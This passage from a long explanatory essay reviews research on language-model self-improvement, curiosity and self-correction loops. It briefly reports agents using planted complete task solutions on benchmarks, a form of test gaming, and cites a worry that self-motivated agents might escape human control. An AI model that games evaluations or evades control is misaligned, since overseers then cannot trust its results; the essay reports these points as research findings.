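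The theory implies a ceiling because the model's favourite answer never changes. Once the model always gives that answer, this score can't improve it further. The calculation also doesn't use the correct answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a likely answer is a good one, and they offer some support for this. In tests of seven models on six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat building an answer word by word.

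They also put a number on one part of the coverage problem. With $y^*(x)$ for the model's favourite answer, they define

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

If the favourite has a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, the coefficient is $(2 + 1000)/2 = 501$, almost all of it from the hard half. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. A method that explores unlikely answers can sometimes use fewer. Both kinds of method search for the model's favourite, so if the favourite is wrong, more samples only make them more likely to find that wrong answer.

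### The gap between solving and checking

A model might still improve if it's better at recognising a right answer than at writing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure that advantage directly. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of a model $f$ against the true answers. Let $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ be the same model's answers after a verifier $g$ has rated them and the scaffold has thrown out, or given less weight to, those with low ratings. The generation-verification gap is

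$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f).$$

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 40 are right. Acting as its own verifier, it accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 it accepts, 60% are right, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If training copies the accepted answers perfectly, the next model is right 60% of the time.

After that, further improvement depends on what kind of mistakes the verifier makes. If it accepts a random third of wrong answers and three quarters of right ones in every round, a second round gives 77%, and further rounds approach 100%. But if it accepted those 20 wrong answers because it shares the misconception behind them, it will accept them again. Everything the new model writes then passes, the gap is zero, and the model stays at 60%. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. They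 think this may be because models settled on wrong answers to some questions.

On trivia questions they found almost no gap. The largest model they tested there got 41% right, and filtering its answers by its own ratings changed that by less than half a point. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either, which is Gwern's point about French nouns. The Sudoku results were more surprising. Only the largest models gained anything on small four-by-four puzzles, even though checking a finished grid is much easier in theory than filling one in. One with 72 billion weights solved 9% of them, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller models probably couldn't check the grids reliably, and a task being easier to check than to solve doesn't help a model that can't do the checking.

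Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how the gap changes over time. They let $U_s$ stand for the model's uncertainty about the answers it writes and $U_v$ for its uncertainty about those it selects after checking, so that lower is better. The difference $G = U_s - U_v$ drives the learning:

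$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG - b).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rates at which solving and checking respond, $k$ is the strength of the drive, and $b/k$ is the gap that remains when learning stops. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, solving catches up with checking, and the gap closes exponentially. The solver's final uncertainty is

$$U_{s,\infty} = \frac{\alpha U_{v,0} - \beta U_{s,0} + \alpha b/k}{\alpha - \beta},$$

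where a subscript 0 marks the starting values. Say solving starts at 1.0 and checking at 0.7, with $b = 0$ and $\alpha$ three times $\beta$. They meet at 0.55, so the solver ends up better than the original checker, because the checker improved too. If the checker never improves ($\beta = 0$), the solver stops at exactly 0.7. That is harsimony's filter bound, which turns out to be a special case.

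Under the equations, the ceiling would disappear if checking improved as fast as solving, because the gap would never close and the uncertainty would keep falling steadily. Sun and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. They say they chose the equations to describe the data and couldn't derive them from how the networks work. The equations fit well over ten rounds of training, but a different pattern could appear later. They also track how sure a model is, and a model can become very sure of something false.

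### Two questions and a majority vote

Suppose a model is asked whether 97 is prime and whether 91 is prime. It answers correctly 60% of the time for 97 (yes) but only 40% of the time for 91 (no, because 91 is 7 times 13). The scaffold samples five answers to each question, treats the majority answer as correct, and retrains the model until its chance of giving an answer equals the chance that a majority of five would have given it.

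If the model is right with probability $p$, a majority of five is right with probability

$$m(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

For 97, that is $0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68$, and for 91 it's 0.32. The scaffold then samples five answers from the new model and does the same.

| Rounds of training | Right about 97 | Right about 91 | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
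| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Confidence here means the probability of the model's most likely answer. After three rounds, confidence is close to 100% for both numbers, but accuracy is still 50%. The scaffold would measure rising agreement and could easily count it as progress, because it can't distinguish the two questions.

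How good the method looks depends on the mix of questions. With eight questions like the one about 97 and two like the one about 91, average accuracy rises from 0.56 to 0.61, then to 0.69, and approaches 0.80. That's a large gain without outside feedback. But a vote over enough of the original model's answers would have scored 0.80 before any training, so the training only removes the need for the vote.

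The same pattern appears in more general settings. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyses many rewards generated only by the model and concludes that they all strengthen its initial tendencies. This helps where the model's confidence matches correctness and reinforces its errors where it doesn't. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems, which is a problem for a loop meant to extend what a model can do. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports accuracy falling after this kind of training, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) attributes such collapses to rewarding agreement rather than correctness.

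### What happens when questions share weights

The example treats each question as if it trained a separate model. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this is a mistake, because in real training all the questions in a batch change the same weights together. They found that at normal batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a model's answer to a question came from that question's own label, and the rest came from the other questions.

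This gives the model a way to correct its answer on 91. Suppose the sampled answers on many other numbers are usually right when they include trial division (dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and usually wrong when they don't. Training on majority votes will then reward trial division, making the model more likely to try dividing 91 by 7, even though the vote on 91 was wrong.

Whether the wrong votes do damage depends on whether they push the weights the same way. Take a batch of 256 questions with 200 right majorities and 56 wrong ones, and suppose, to keep it simple, that each right label pushes the weights one unit in a common direction. Those pushes add up to 200. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their total is only about $\sqrt{56}$, or 7.5. If they all push the same way, the total is 56. Wilson and colleagues prove a general version. In a large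 batch, unrelated errors shrink to nothing relative to the correct signal, however many there are. Errors with something in common leave a sideways push, relative to the correct one, of size

$$\varepsilon \, \frac{s_e}{s_g} \sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the pushes from errors and from correct labels, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far each kind lines up. A bigger batch doesn't remove it.

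They checked this by corrupting correct labels. When they flipped about 20% at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction, but when they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length, it mostly pointed in other directions. The errors of actual majority votes resembled the random errors. In one training run, 13 of the 66 hard problems that started with a wrong majority answer ended with a right one, although the model never trained on them.

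This is the best reply to the two-question example, and it shows that a model can still learn the right answer to a question its majority vote first got wrong. But there is still a ceiling, since 84.5% of majority votes on a standard set of maths problems were right after training on true labels, compared with 77.2% after training on majority votes and 74.7% before training. The training runs were also short and used only one model. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where one misconception affects many questions. If the model labels 91 as prime because it treats any odd number that doesn't end in 5 as probably prime, it will make the same mistake on 49, 77 and 119, and those errors won't cancel.

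### Systems that learned from the rules alone

Game-playing programs look like a counterexample to the claim that self-teaching has a ceiling. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the program used no human games, only the rules and a learning procedure, both of which take little space to write down.

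A learner with limited computing power can get a lot of useful structure from working out the consequences of what it already has, even though standard measures of information show no increase. This answers the simplest argument for a ceiling, that a closed system can't improve because it can't create information. The rules of Go, for example, already determine the best move in every position, but only a being with unlimited computing power could derive everything about the game from them at once. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a measure of what a limited learner can extract. It gives Conway's Game of Life as another example, a grid of cells in which a few simple rules produce very complicated patterns.

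The filter argument holds up better in the test because the rules of Go act as a perfect verifier. At the end of each game, a scoring program counts the score and determines the winner. Its result is correct whether the players are beginners or stronger than any human, so it keeps working however much they improve. The observer wants a Go program that wins, and the scoring program measures exactly that. The result doesn't show which individual moves were good, but over many games, good moves lead to more wins.

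If two copies of a Go program had to decide by agreement who had won, and both overvalued large, loosely held areas of the board, they would award games to whoever had more of them. Training would then make them more confident in the mistake, as it did with 91, even if the rest of the learning procedure stayed the same. AlphaZero could correct its mistaken judgements because the rules of Go determined who won its games.

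In the discussion under the 2022 post, harsimony suggested that the opponent acts as the filter in self-play. A program that plays only against random moves soon wins every game and stops learning, while a beginner that always loses to a superhuman opponent learns nothing from the results. An equal opponent keeps the results informative. Gwern replied that this depends on the learning method, since a program that copies its opponent's moves would get about 80 excellent examples from every game it lost to a superhuman player. In Schaul's terms, the opponent helps with coverage by producing positions at the right level, while the rules provide the feedback. Gwern and harsimony agree that even with both coverage and feedback, a program of fixed size must eventually level off unless it's big enough to solve the game, which is Schaul's resource condition.

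Proofs are like Go in this respect, because a proof checker doesn't get less reliable as theorems get harder. Code is fairly similar. Gwern suggests that a programming model could set itself any number of problems once it had learned to predict what code does when it runs. But tests are less reliable than the rules of Go, because a program can pass all of them and still be wrong.

### Where the two sides disagree

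Schaul accepts that Socratic learning needs a reliable critic, and Gwern, on the other side, accepts that self-play can go very far where a simulator supplies the results. They could agree about every example so far, from French nouns to Go. The remaining dispute is whether a model can produce trustworthy feedback on open questions, where no program can check the answer.

If a model marks its own essays on whether a city should build a tram line, any bias in its writing is likely to be in its marking too. Schaul, who gives debate as an example of a language game, might have two instances debate the question and a third pick the winner. This produces a score, but the score measures what persuades the third instance. If all three share a bias towards confident predictions about passenger numbers, the debaters will learn to make more of them.

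Schaul answers that the meta-critic can notice the problem afterwards and drop the debate game. To do that, it has to be able to tell that the essays have become worse. He mentions a set of test tasks that represent what the observer cares about. These would work for a while, but somebody has to supply them from outside, and the agent may outgrow them. Once it does, the meta-critic is a filter like any other, and the argument about short stories applies to it. Its job is easier than that of a critic that marks every sentence, since it only has to judge whether a game does more good than harm. That may raise the ceiling a good deal without removing it.

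In Sun and colleagues' equations, the dispute is about whether $\beta$ can keep up with $\alpha$ on such questions, meaning whether the model's judgement can improve as fast as its writing. They assume that it can't. Schaul's argument requires something close to the opposite, but he doesn't claim to know how to achieve it. He leaves open whether a measure such as the agent's own learning progress could keep the process both varied and on course when an agent writes and chooses its own games.

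## The view that a running loop is not curiosity

Schaul mentions learning progress as a possible guide for an agent that chooses its own games. It has been central to research on artificial curiosity since 1991. Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of that research, apply its standards to language model agents and find that few qualify as curious. They say the agents explore "stochastically", meaning that they try varied things without choosing them for what they could learn. A loop that writes one question after another clearly explores in this way.

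### Changing the input and changing the prediction

Suppose a scaffold connects a model to a potted plant through a pump and a soil moisture sensor. The model tells the pump to add 50 millilitres of water, and the reading rises from 20 to 30. It tells the pump to add another 100, and the reading rises to 50. The scaffold puts both results into the context, so the model's next instruction may well be different.

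Amayuelas and colleagues call this interaction-level exploration. The actions and the context vary, but the function that turns context into output stays the same. They contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which some part of the system gets better at predicting the environment because of what has just happened. For example, the system might keep an estimate that every 10 millilitres adds two points, and correct it after each watering. That estimate could be stored in the weights, a text file or a small program.

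Many techniques called exploration change only the input or the sampling. A scaffold can pick less likely words, draw ten answers instead of one, search a tree of reasoning steps or paste in documents. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that these methods are useful and that curiosity needs interaction. But none of these methods, by itself, makes the system better at predicting what the plant will do.

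### Rewards for surprise and rewards for progress

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, starts from how babies behave. A baby that isn't hungry or thirsty still moves its eyes, fingers and tongue to find out what happens. It soon gets bored with things it understands well and with things it can't understand at all.

Schmidhuber's 1990 design had one neural network that predicted what the agent would sense next and another that chose actions. The second network earned a reward in proportion to the first one's errors, so the agent went wherever the predictions were bad. This works if the predictor can learn from its errors, but an agent that finds a source of pure noise stays there for good. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an agent that never leaves a screen full of static. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding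 the predictor's improvement instead.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compare the two rules. In simplified notation, let $e_{\text{before}}$ be the error on an observation before the predictor learns from it, and $e_{\text{after}}$ the error on the same observation afterwards. Then

$$r_{\text{error}} = e_{\text{before}}, \qquad r_{\text{progress}} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}.$$

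For example, a predictor might watch two screens. One shows a fresh coin flip on every visit, so the predictor can do no better than give heads a probability of 50%, and its error stays at 0.5. The other shows a pattern that the predictor can learn, so its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.

| Visit | Coin, error rule | Pattern, error rule | Coin, progress rule | Pattern, progress rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
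| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total after 100 | 50 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent watches coin flips indefinitely under the error rule. Under the progress rule, it prefers the pattern, which it learns in two visits. It then has no reason to look at either screen and has to find something new. It can also learn where new things are likely to be. Schmidhuber describes a room where each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and each blue box contains noise, so the agent only has to learn to open the next red box.

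The error rule can still do well where there is little noise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, mostly Atari games. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although the agents never received the score as a reward. In Breakout, for instance, hitting bricks makes the wall more complicated and harder to predict. But when the researchers gave an agent in a maze control of a TV, it could reward itself without making any progress.

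A self-questioning loop has a similar weakness, because the model produces the text that is supposed to surprise it. Amayuelas and colleagues make this criticism of Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a training method that gives the model a bonus based on how improbable its own response was. The bonus may produce useful variety, but it provides no information about how the world responds.

The progress rule can also reward an agent that has learned nothing. Suppose the coin lands heads and the predictor raises its probability of heads from 50% to 60%. Its error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the agent earns 0.1. Bhaskara and Wang therefore train a second network to estimate how much error will remain after learning ends, and subtract that estimate from the current error. The agent then earns nothing from the coin once the estimate reaches 0.5. In a small grid world that mixed learnable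 and random events, this reward produced more accurate predictors than rewarding raw error or visits to unfamiliar places.

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) goes much further and uses the steepness of the learning curve to explain art, music and jokes. A narrower claim about people has some support. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) cites 2021 research which found that people track their own learning progress as they explore.

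### The five conditions and a plain loop

Schmidhuber's 2010 paper lists four ingredients of a curious agent: a model that predicts the world, an algorithm that improves the model, a reward for the improvement, and a learner that chooses actions to earn the reward. Amayuelas and colleagues adapt these into five conditions for language model agents. One difficulty is that a language model starts out knowing a lot. If it correctly predicts on its first try that water will raise the reading, it has used what it learned in training and hasn't yet learned anything from this plant.

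The loop can also run without the pump and the sensor. A person types "Why is my plant wilting?", and the scaffold repeatedly prompts the model to write a question about something doubtful and then answer it. The model writes that the soil may be too wet, then writes a question about whether overwatering would also turn the leaves yellow. It answers yes and goes on to a question about the roots.

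The first condition is that the system must predict how the environment will respond to its actions. Experimenters can test this by scoring its predictions against what happens. The plain loop fails this condition because the model predicts only the next words of a transcript. It may be unsure how to phrase a sentence about roots, but that uncertainty has nothing to do with the state of the roots.

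The second is to *update from interaction*. The proposed test gives one agent observations and withholds them from a control agent, then checks whether the first agent's errors on new cases fall further than the control's. The plain loop receives no observations, so it could only serve as the control.

The third is to *act to learn*. If two actions are about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and lose that preference when experimenters switch off its curiosity signal. The plain loop has no such signal. The model generates a question about roots because that is a likely continuation of the text. The question may be good, and the instruction to look for doubtful points probably helps, but the scaffold does not estimate how much the answer would improve a prediction.

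The fourth is to *retain the improvement*. Clearing the system's context should leave its predictions accurate, and clearing its memory too should make them worse. Schmidhuber's early programs retained improvements automatically because learning changed the network itself. The plain loop loses everything when its context is cleared. A file would preserve what the model wrote about roots, but not an improved prediction.

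The fifth condition is to *choose what to investigate*, which means deciding what is worth predicting, perhaps by inventing a problem or a measure of success. The loop does a little better on this condition because the model picks each question, although a person chose the plant. The agents in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) had no task, so they picked the subject too. Amayuelas and colleagues require the fifth condition only for open-ended curiosity, so an agent that met the other four while studying a plant somebody gave it would still count as curious.

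Pure thought may still meet these conditions, even though a mathematician has no sensor either. Schmidhuber counts pure mathematicians among the curious, and a system he built between 1997 and 2002 suggests how they could meet the conditions. Its two modules proposed small programs and bet on what would happen when the system ran them, and the winner took the loser's stake. The modules were predicting the results of computations, which neither could make up.

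A self-questioning loop could do the same with Plant's function. The model would predict the value after eight steps, the scaffold would run the function and get 162, and the system would record the error. The loop would still rely on outside feedback, because a program would supply the answer.

### Learning within the context

The model with the pump will probably predict the next reading better after twenty waterings than after two, although its weights haven't changed. This is called in-context learning. Some researchers describe it as a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the model starts with many possible accounts of how things work and assigns higher probability to those that fit the examples in its context. This process sounds a lot like updating from interaction.

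Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept that a running loop is not curiosity. They grant that in-context learning can meet the conditions of predicting and updating, but not, by itself, those of acting to learn and retaining the improvement. The model orders water because its task calls for it, whether or not that amount would be informative. When the scaffold drops old readings to make room, the improvement is lost too.

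They add that different prompting can't fix either failure, though they say a system designed around in-context learning could become curious. The claim about prompting seems too strong, or at least it depends on what counts as prompting. A scaffold could tell the model to predict the results of several amounts, choose the amount whose result would change its rule most, and write the revised rule to a file.

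Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tried to build part of such a system. They used a frozen model as the predictor and trained a separate program to choose actions that would help it learn. The original progress rule tests the predictor again on an observation it has just learned from, and an in-context learner has no general way to do this. Their substitute measures how much worse the later predictions become if one observation is hidden:

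$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \left[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t' \setminus t})\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is the frozen predictor, $s_{t'}$ is a later observation, $h_{t'}$ is everything that came before it, and $h_{t' \setminus t}$ is the same history with observation $t$ hidden. If hiding Monday's soil reading makes the rest of the week much harder to predict, the agent gets a large reward for Monday's reading.

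But Monday's reading helps to predict Tuesday's partly because wet soil stays wet. The reward includes that help, even though the model learns nothing from it about how soil works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any reward computed from a finite number of such predictions, there is some environment where the reward's average value differs from the amount the agent has really learned.

The result is better when an action's outcome doesn't depend on the current state, as when the agent waters a fresh pot each time. The reward then approaches the right value as the run gets longer, and the trained programs explored well. So a frozen model can guide at least some curious behaviour with help from a trained component. A biased reward might also be good enough in practice for many other settings.

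### Tools, training and the whole system

Another reply is that many deployed agents already have something like the pump and sensor, since they run commands, read the results and change course. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that agents can see useful things without learning from them, and cite an experiment in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026).

The experimenters put the complete solution to each task where an agent was likely to find it. On AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of attempts, but used it in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37 to 50%. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer raised its use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%.

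It's hard to know how much to conclude from this. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. An agent might also notice the answer but not use it because doing so looks like cheating. And the experiment measures whether agents use what they find, not whether their predictions improve, though the two are related.

Reinforcement learning, including the self-teaching described earlier, does change the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that it usually does so between episodes, whereas curiosity has to guide what the agent does now. If a developer retrains the model overnight on the day's waterings, it may predict better tomorrow, but it couldn't use those predictions to choose today's experiments. The dispute is partly about how soon the weights change, and they acknowledge that methods that update the weights during an episode make the distinction less clear.

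A defender of loops might say that all this concentrates too much on the model, when we should judge the model together with its memory and scaffold. Amayuelas and colleagues agree. They describe an agent as a system

$$S = \langle p_\theta, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{P}, \pi \rangle,$$

where $p_\theta$ is the language model, $\mathcal{M}$ predicts the environment, $\mathcal{P}$ is whatever the system keeps, and $\pi$ chooses actions. Voyager, the Minecraft agent that saves programs that worked, still fails by this standard. It has a memory, but it doesn't score predictions about how the game will respond, so it can't choose actions to improve them.

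They think WorldLLM meets the first four conditions, even though its weights are frozen. It keeps written hypotheses about how its environment behaves, chooses actions using rewards based on those hypotheses, and revises them in light of the results. Raw prediction error worked best as the reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate, which is a slight problem for the theory. Another system, AutoDiscovery, chooses questions by how far an experiment on real data changes the model's belief in a hypothesis, but people supply the datasets.

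Under this argument, a language model could be part of a curious agent. When outsiders can't inspect how a system works, Amayuelas and colleagues say only that its curiosity "has not been demonstrated", because relevant computation might be happening inside the model. They can be more definite about the plain loop, at least on the points that depend on its design.

### What lasts from one session to the next

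Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that language model agents lack the stable identity of normal agents, even with memory and tools. They distinguish continuity (staying the same agent during a session) from persistence (staying the same agent across sessions). If an agent has neither, it's unclear what a lasting aim would belong to.

They give four reasons: the model keeps no state between calls, it can answer the same prompt differently each time, small changes in wording can change its answer a lot, and it can deal with things only through text. Adding a memory doesn't remove these problems, because in their words "memory is just another form of context". Suppose the plant agent's file says "Find out why the lower leaves yellow first". Tomorrow's instance may treat this as its main project, or as a minor chore if somebody has reworded the note. If two agents share the same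 weights and most of the same notes, it's also hard to say where one agent ends and the other begins.

Perrier and Bennett recognise that people are inconsistent and forgetful too. They reply that a person persists however anyone describes them, and that a company persists through stable legal practices, whereas a language model agent depends on how someone selects and words its context. They answer the objection that only performance matters by saying that the problem may be harmless in low-risk uses but serious in long, high-stakes plans. They propose measuring how stable each agent is.

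That is a sensible proposal, since their paper makes an argument and doesn't report such measurements. Sensitivity to wording comes in degrees, and an agent whose behaviour hardly changed across a thousand rewordings would be much more persistent than they suggest. Their argument is also stronger against the claim that loops produce motivation than against the claim that they accumulate work, because work can build up across sessions without a lasting agent, as it did with Carlini's compiler.

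### Interest in the task itself

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion from theories of creativity. They distinguish functionalist creativity, which concerns whether a product is new, surprising and valuable, from ontological creativity, which concerns how it came to exist and who made it. They accept that agents already have some functionalist creativity, and mention a new formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 found by spotting a pattern.

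For the second kind, they say agents lack intrinsic motivation, continued learning from experience, and intentions of their own. An agent can choose its next action, but it can't refuse to produce a response. Psychologists have found that people tend to be more creative when a task interests them and when they discover the problem themselves.

Unlike the curiosity researchers, Franceschelli and Musolesi call rewards for learning or exploration an "approximate, synthetic version" of intrinsic motivation, because such rewards only encourage useful kinds of search. Real intrinsic motivation, in their view, would involve enjoying the task or changing it to make it more enjoyable. An agent could therefore meet all five of Amayuelas and colleagues' conditions without being motivated in this sense. Franceschelli and Musolesi connect the missing qualities to a lack of consciousness, which makes their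 claim much harder to test than one about prediction errors. They also aren't sure that people should want agents to have real intrinsic motivation, since an agent that followed its own interests might do useless work or escape human control.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, take the opposite approach and look only at behaviour. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to rate coding tasks highly and gave counting to a billion a low rating. In separate sessions, they usually chose the task they had rated higher. Higher ratings also correlated with somewhat better work, as judged by another language model (correlations of 0.33 to 0.41).

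These results are evidence of stable preferences, and Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, without claiming that they feel any. But there are more ordinary explanations. A model may have learned from human writing which tasks people find interesting, or it may give high ratings to tasks it can do well, which would also explain the link between ratings and performance. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the ratings, and telling the models that their effort was pointless made their work worse, so part of whatever motivation they had came from the framing of the prompt. The researchers also wrote the list of tasks, and in the tests of choice they gave the model two tasks and required it to pick one and do it.

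## Does questioning its own answers, or consulting copies, make a model more accurate?

Accuracy is easier to test than motivation, because a researcher can score a model's answers before and after the loop runs. The loops in this section leave the weights unchanged, so any gain must come from calling a model more often. Because nine calls usually produce a more accurate answer than one, a fair test of a nine-call loop also compares it with a simpler use of nine calls, such as a majority vote.

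### Criticising and revising a draft

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built a well-known loop in which a model edits its own work:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model writes feedback on the draft. Its prompt includes examples of feedback that points to a particular fault and suggests a change.
3. The model rewrites the draft, with the feedback and all earlier drafts in its context.

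The scaffold repeats steps 2 and 3 up to four times, or until the feedback indicates the draft is good enough. For example, a user asks for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N, and the model writes one that adds them one at a time. Its feedback is that this is slow and the formula $N(N+1)/2$ would be better, so it rewrites the program using the formula.

The gains were large on tasks with no single right answer. In conversations with GPT-4, judges preferred the revised reply to the original 74.6% of the time. Some of the gain came from revising even without feedback. When making up acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 on its first draft, 48.0 after revision with no feedback, and 56.4 with the full method.

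Reviewing its own answers raised GPT-4's accuracy on maths problems only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. A model that has written a rude email can often recognise the rudeness on rereading it, but finding a wrong step in a calculation takes much the same ability as getting the step right. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than five points.

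A model that revises without a clear standard may also keep making and undoing similar changes without improving the text. In *Interfeeding multiple LLMs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes having o4-mini revise a three-paragraph explanation of Moore's law fifty times, without seeing the earlier versions. The text shrank to two paragraphs, and the model often made a change, reversed it, then made a similar one. The user didn't think the quality had improved. This is only an anecdote about one text.

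### Saving lessons from failed attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory so that a model could use one failed attempt to help with the next. The model attempts the task, and an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson. The scaffold puts up to three of these lessons into the context of later attempts.

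In one task, an agent in a text-based simulated house has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches six drawers, then picks up the mug from desk 1. The lamp is on the same desk, but the agent goes to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. After the attempt fails, it writes a note that the lamp is on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the second attempt, it succeeds in three actions. Over repeated trials, agents that kept notes like this completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

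The agents had a lot of outside feedback. The simulator reported when a task was complete, and in the most successful version, a hand-written rule stopped any agent that kept repeating itself or took more than 30 actions.

For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests, but a computer ran them. GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. The quality of the tests probably explains the difference. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

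Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language. GPT-4 solved 60% unaided and 68% with both tests and written lessons. It stayed at 60% with tests alone and fell to 52% with lessons alone, because without tests it couldn't identify which programs already worked and made harmful changes to them. A difference of eight points is only four problems here, but larger studies found the same kind of damage.

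### The answer key inside the loop

In Reflexion's question-answering test, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry the questions it had got wrong. Researchers call a correct answer used this way an oracle label. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023; a different group from the Huang and colleagues who worked on sharpening) showed how much these labels matter. They tested two conditions, letting models revise each answer up to twice in both. In one, a scaffold stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was right, and in the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

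| Model and test | First answer | One revision, no key | Two revisions, no key | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, right answers are kept and only wrong ones get another try, so even random guessing would look like self-correction. The common-sense test has five options per question. If a program replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the options it hadn't tried, two guesses would fix half the errors on average. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, which is almost all of the improvement in the table.

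Without the key, the model has to avoid spoiling its right answers. Let $a$ be its initial accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong answers it repairs and $s$ the share of right answers it spoils. Revision then changes its accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,s.$$

GPT-4 scores 95.5% on school maths, so correcting half of its errors would add 2.25 points. Changing 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain. For self-questioning to help, a more accurate model therefore has to spoil a much smaller share of its right answers.

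Asking a model to revise its answer can cause mistakes. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that he spends $75 in 30 days. When it was then told to find problems with its answer, it claimed to have found one and changed the answer to a wrong one. The wording of the request affects how much accuracy falls. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, scored 62% on school maths before revising. After one revision, it scored 43.5% when asked to report serious problems and 58% when asked to verify its answer. None of the wordings that Huang and colleagues tried raised the accuracy of Llama-2 or GPT-4-Turbo.

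Huang and colleagues also found that some gains came from poor initial instructions. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them. ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67% after feedback about the missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft, and revising lowered this to 75.1%.

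These findings were about reasoning. Huang and colleagues accept that models can usefully revise a reply's style or make it safer, since models are better at judging style and safety than reasoning. They also recommend using outside feedback wherever it's available.

### Models that check themselves while reasoning

The models of 2023 had mostly not been trained in this kind of revision. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long reasoning before they reply, often including checks and second attempts. Much of the self-questioning loop now happens within a single call to the model.

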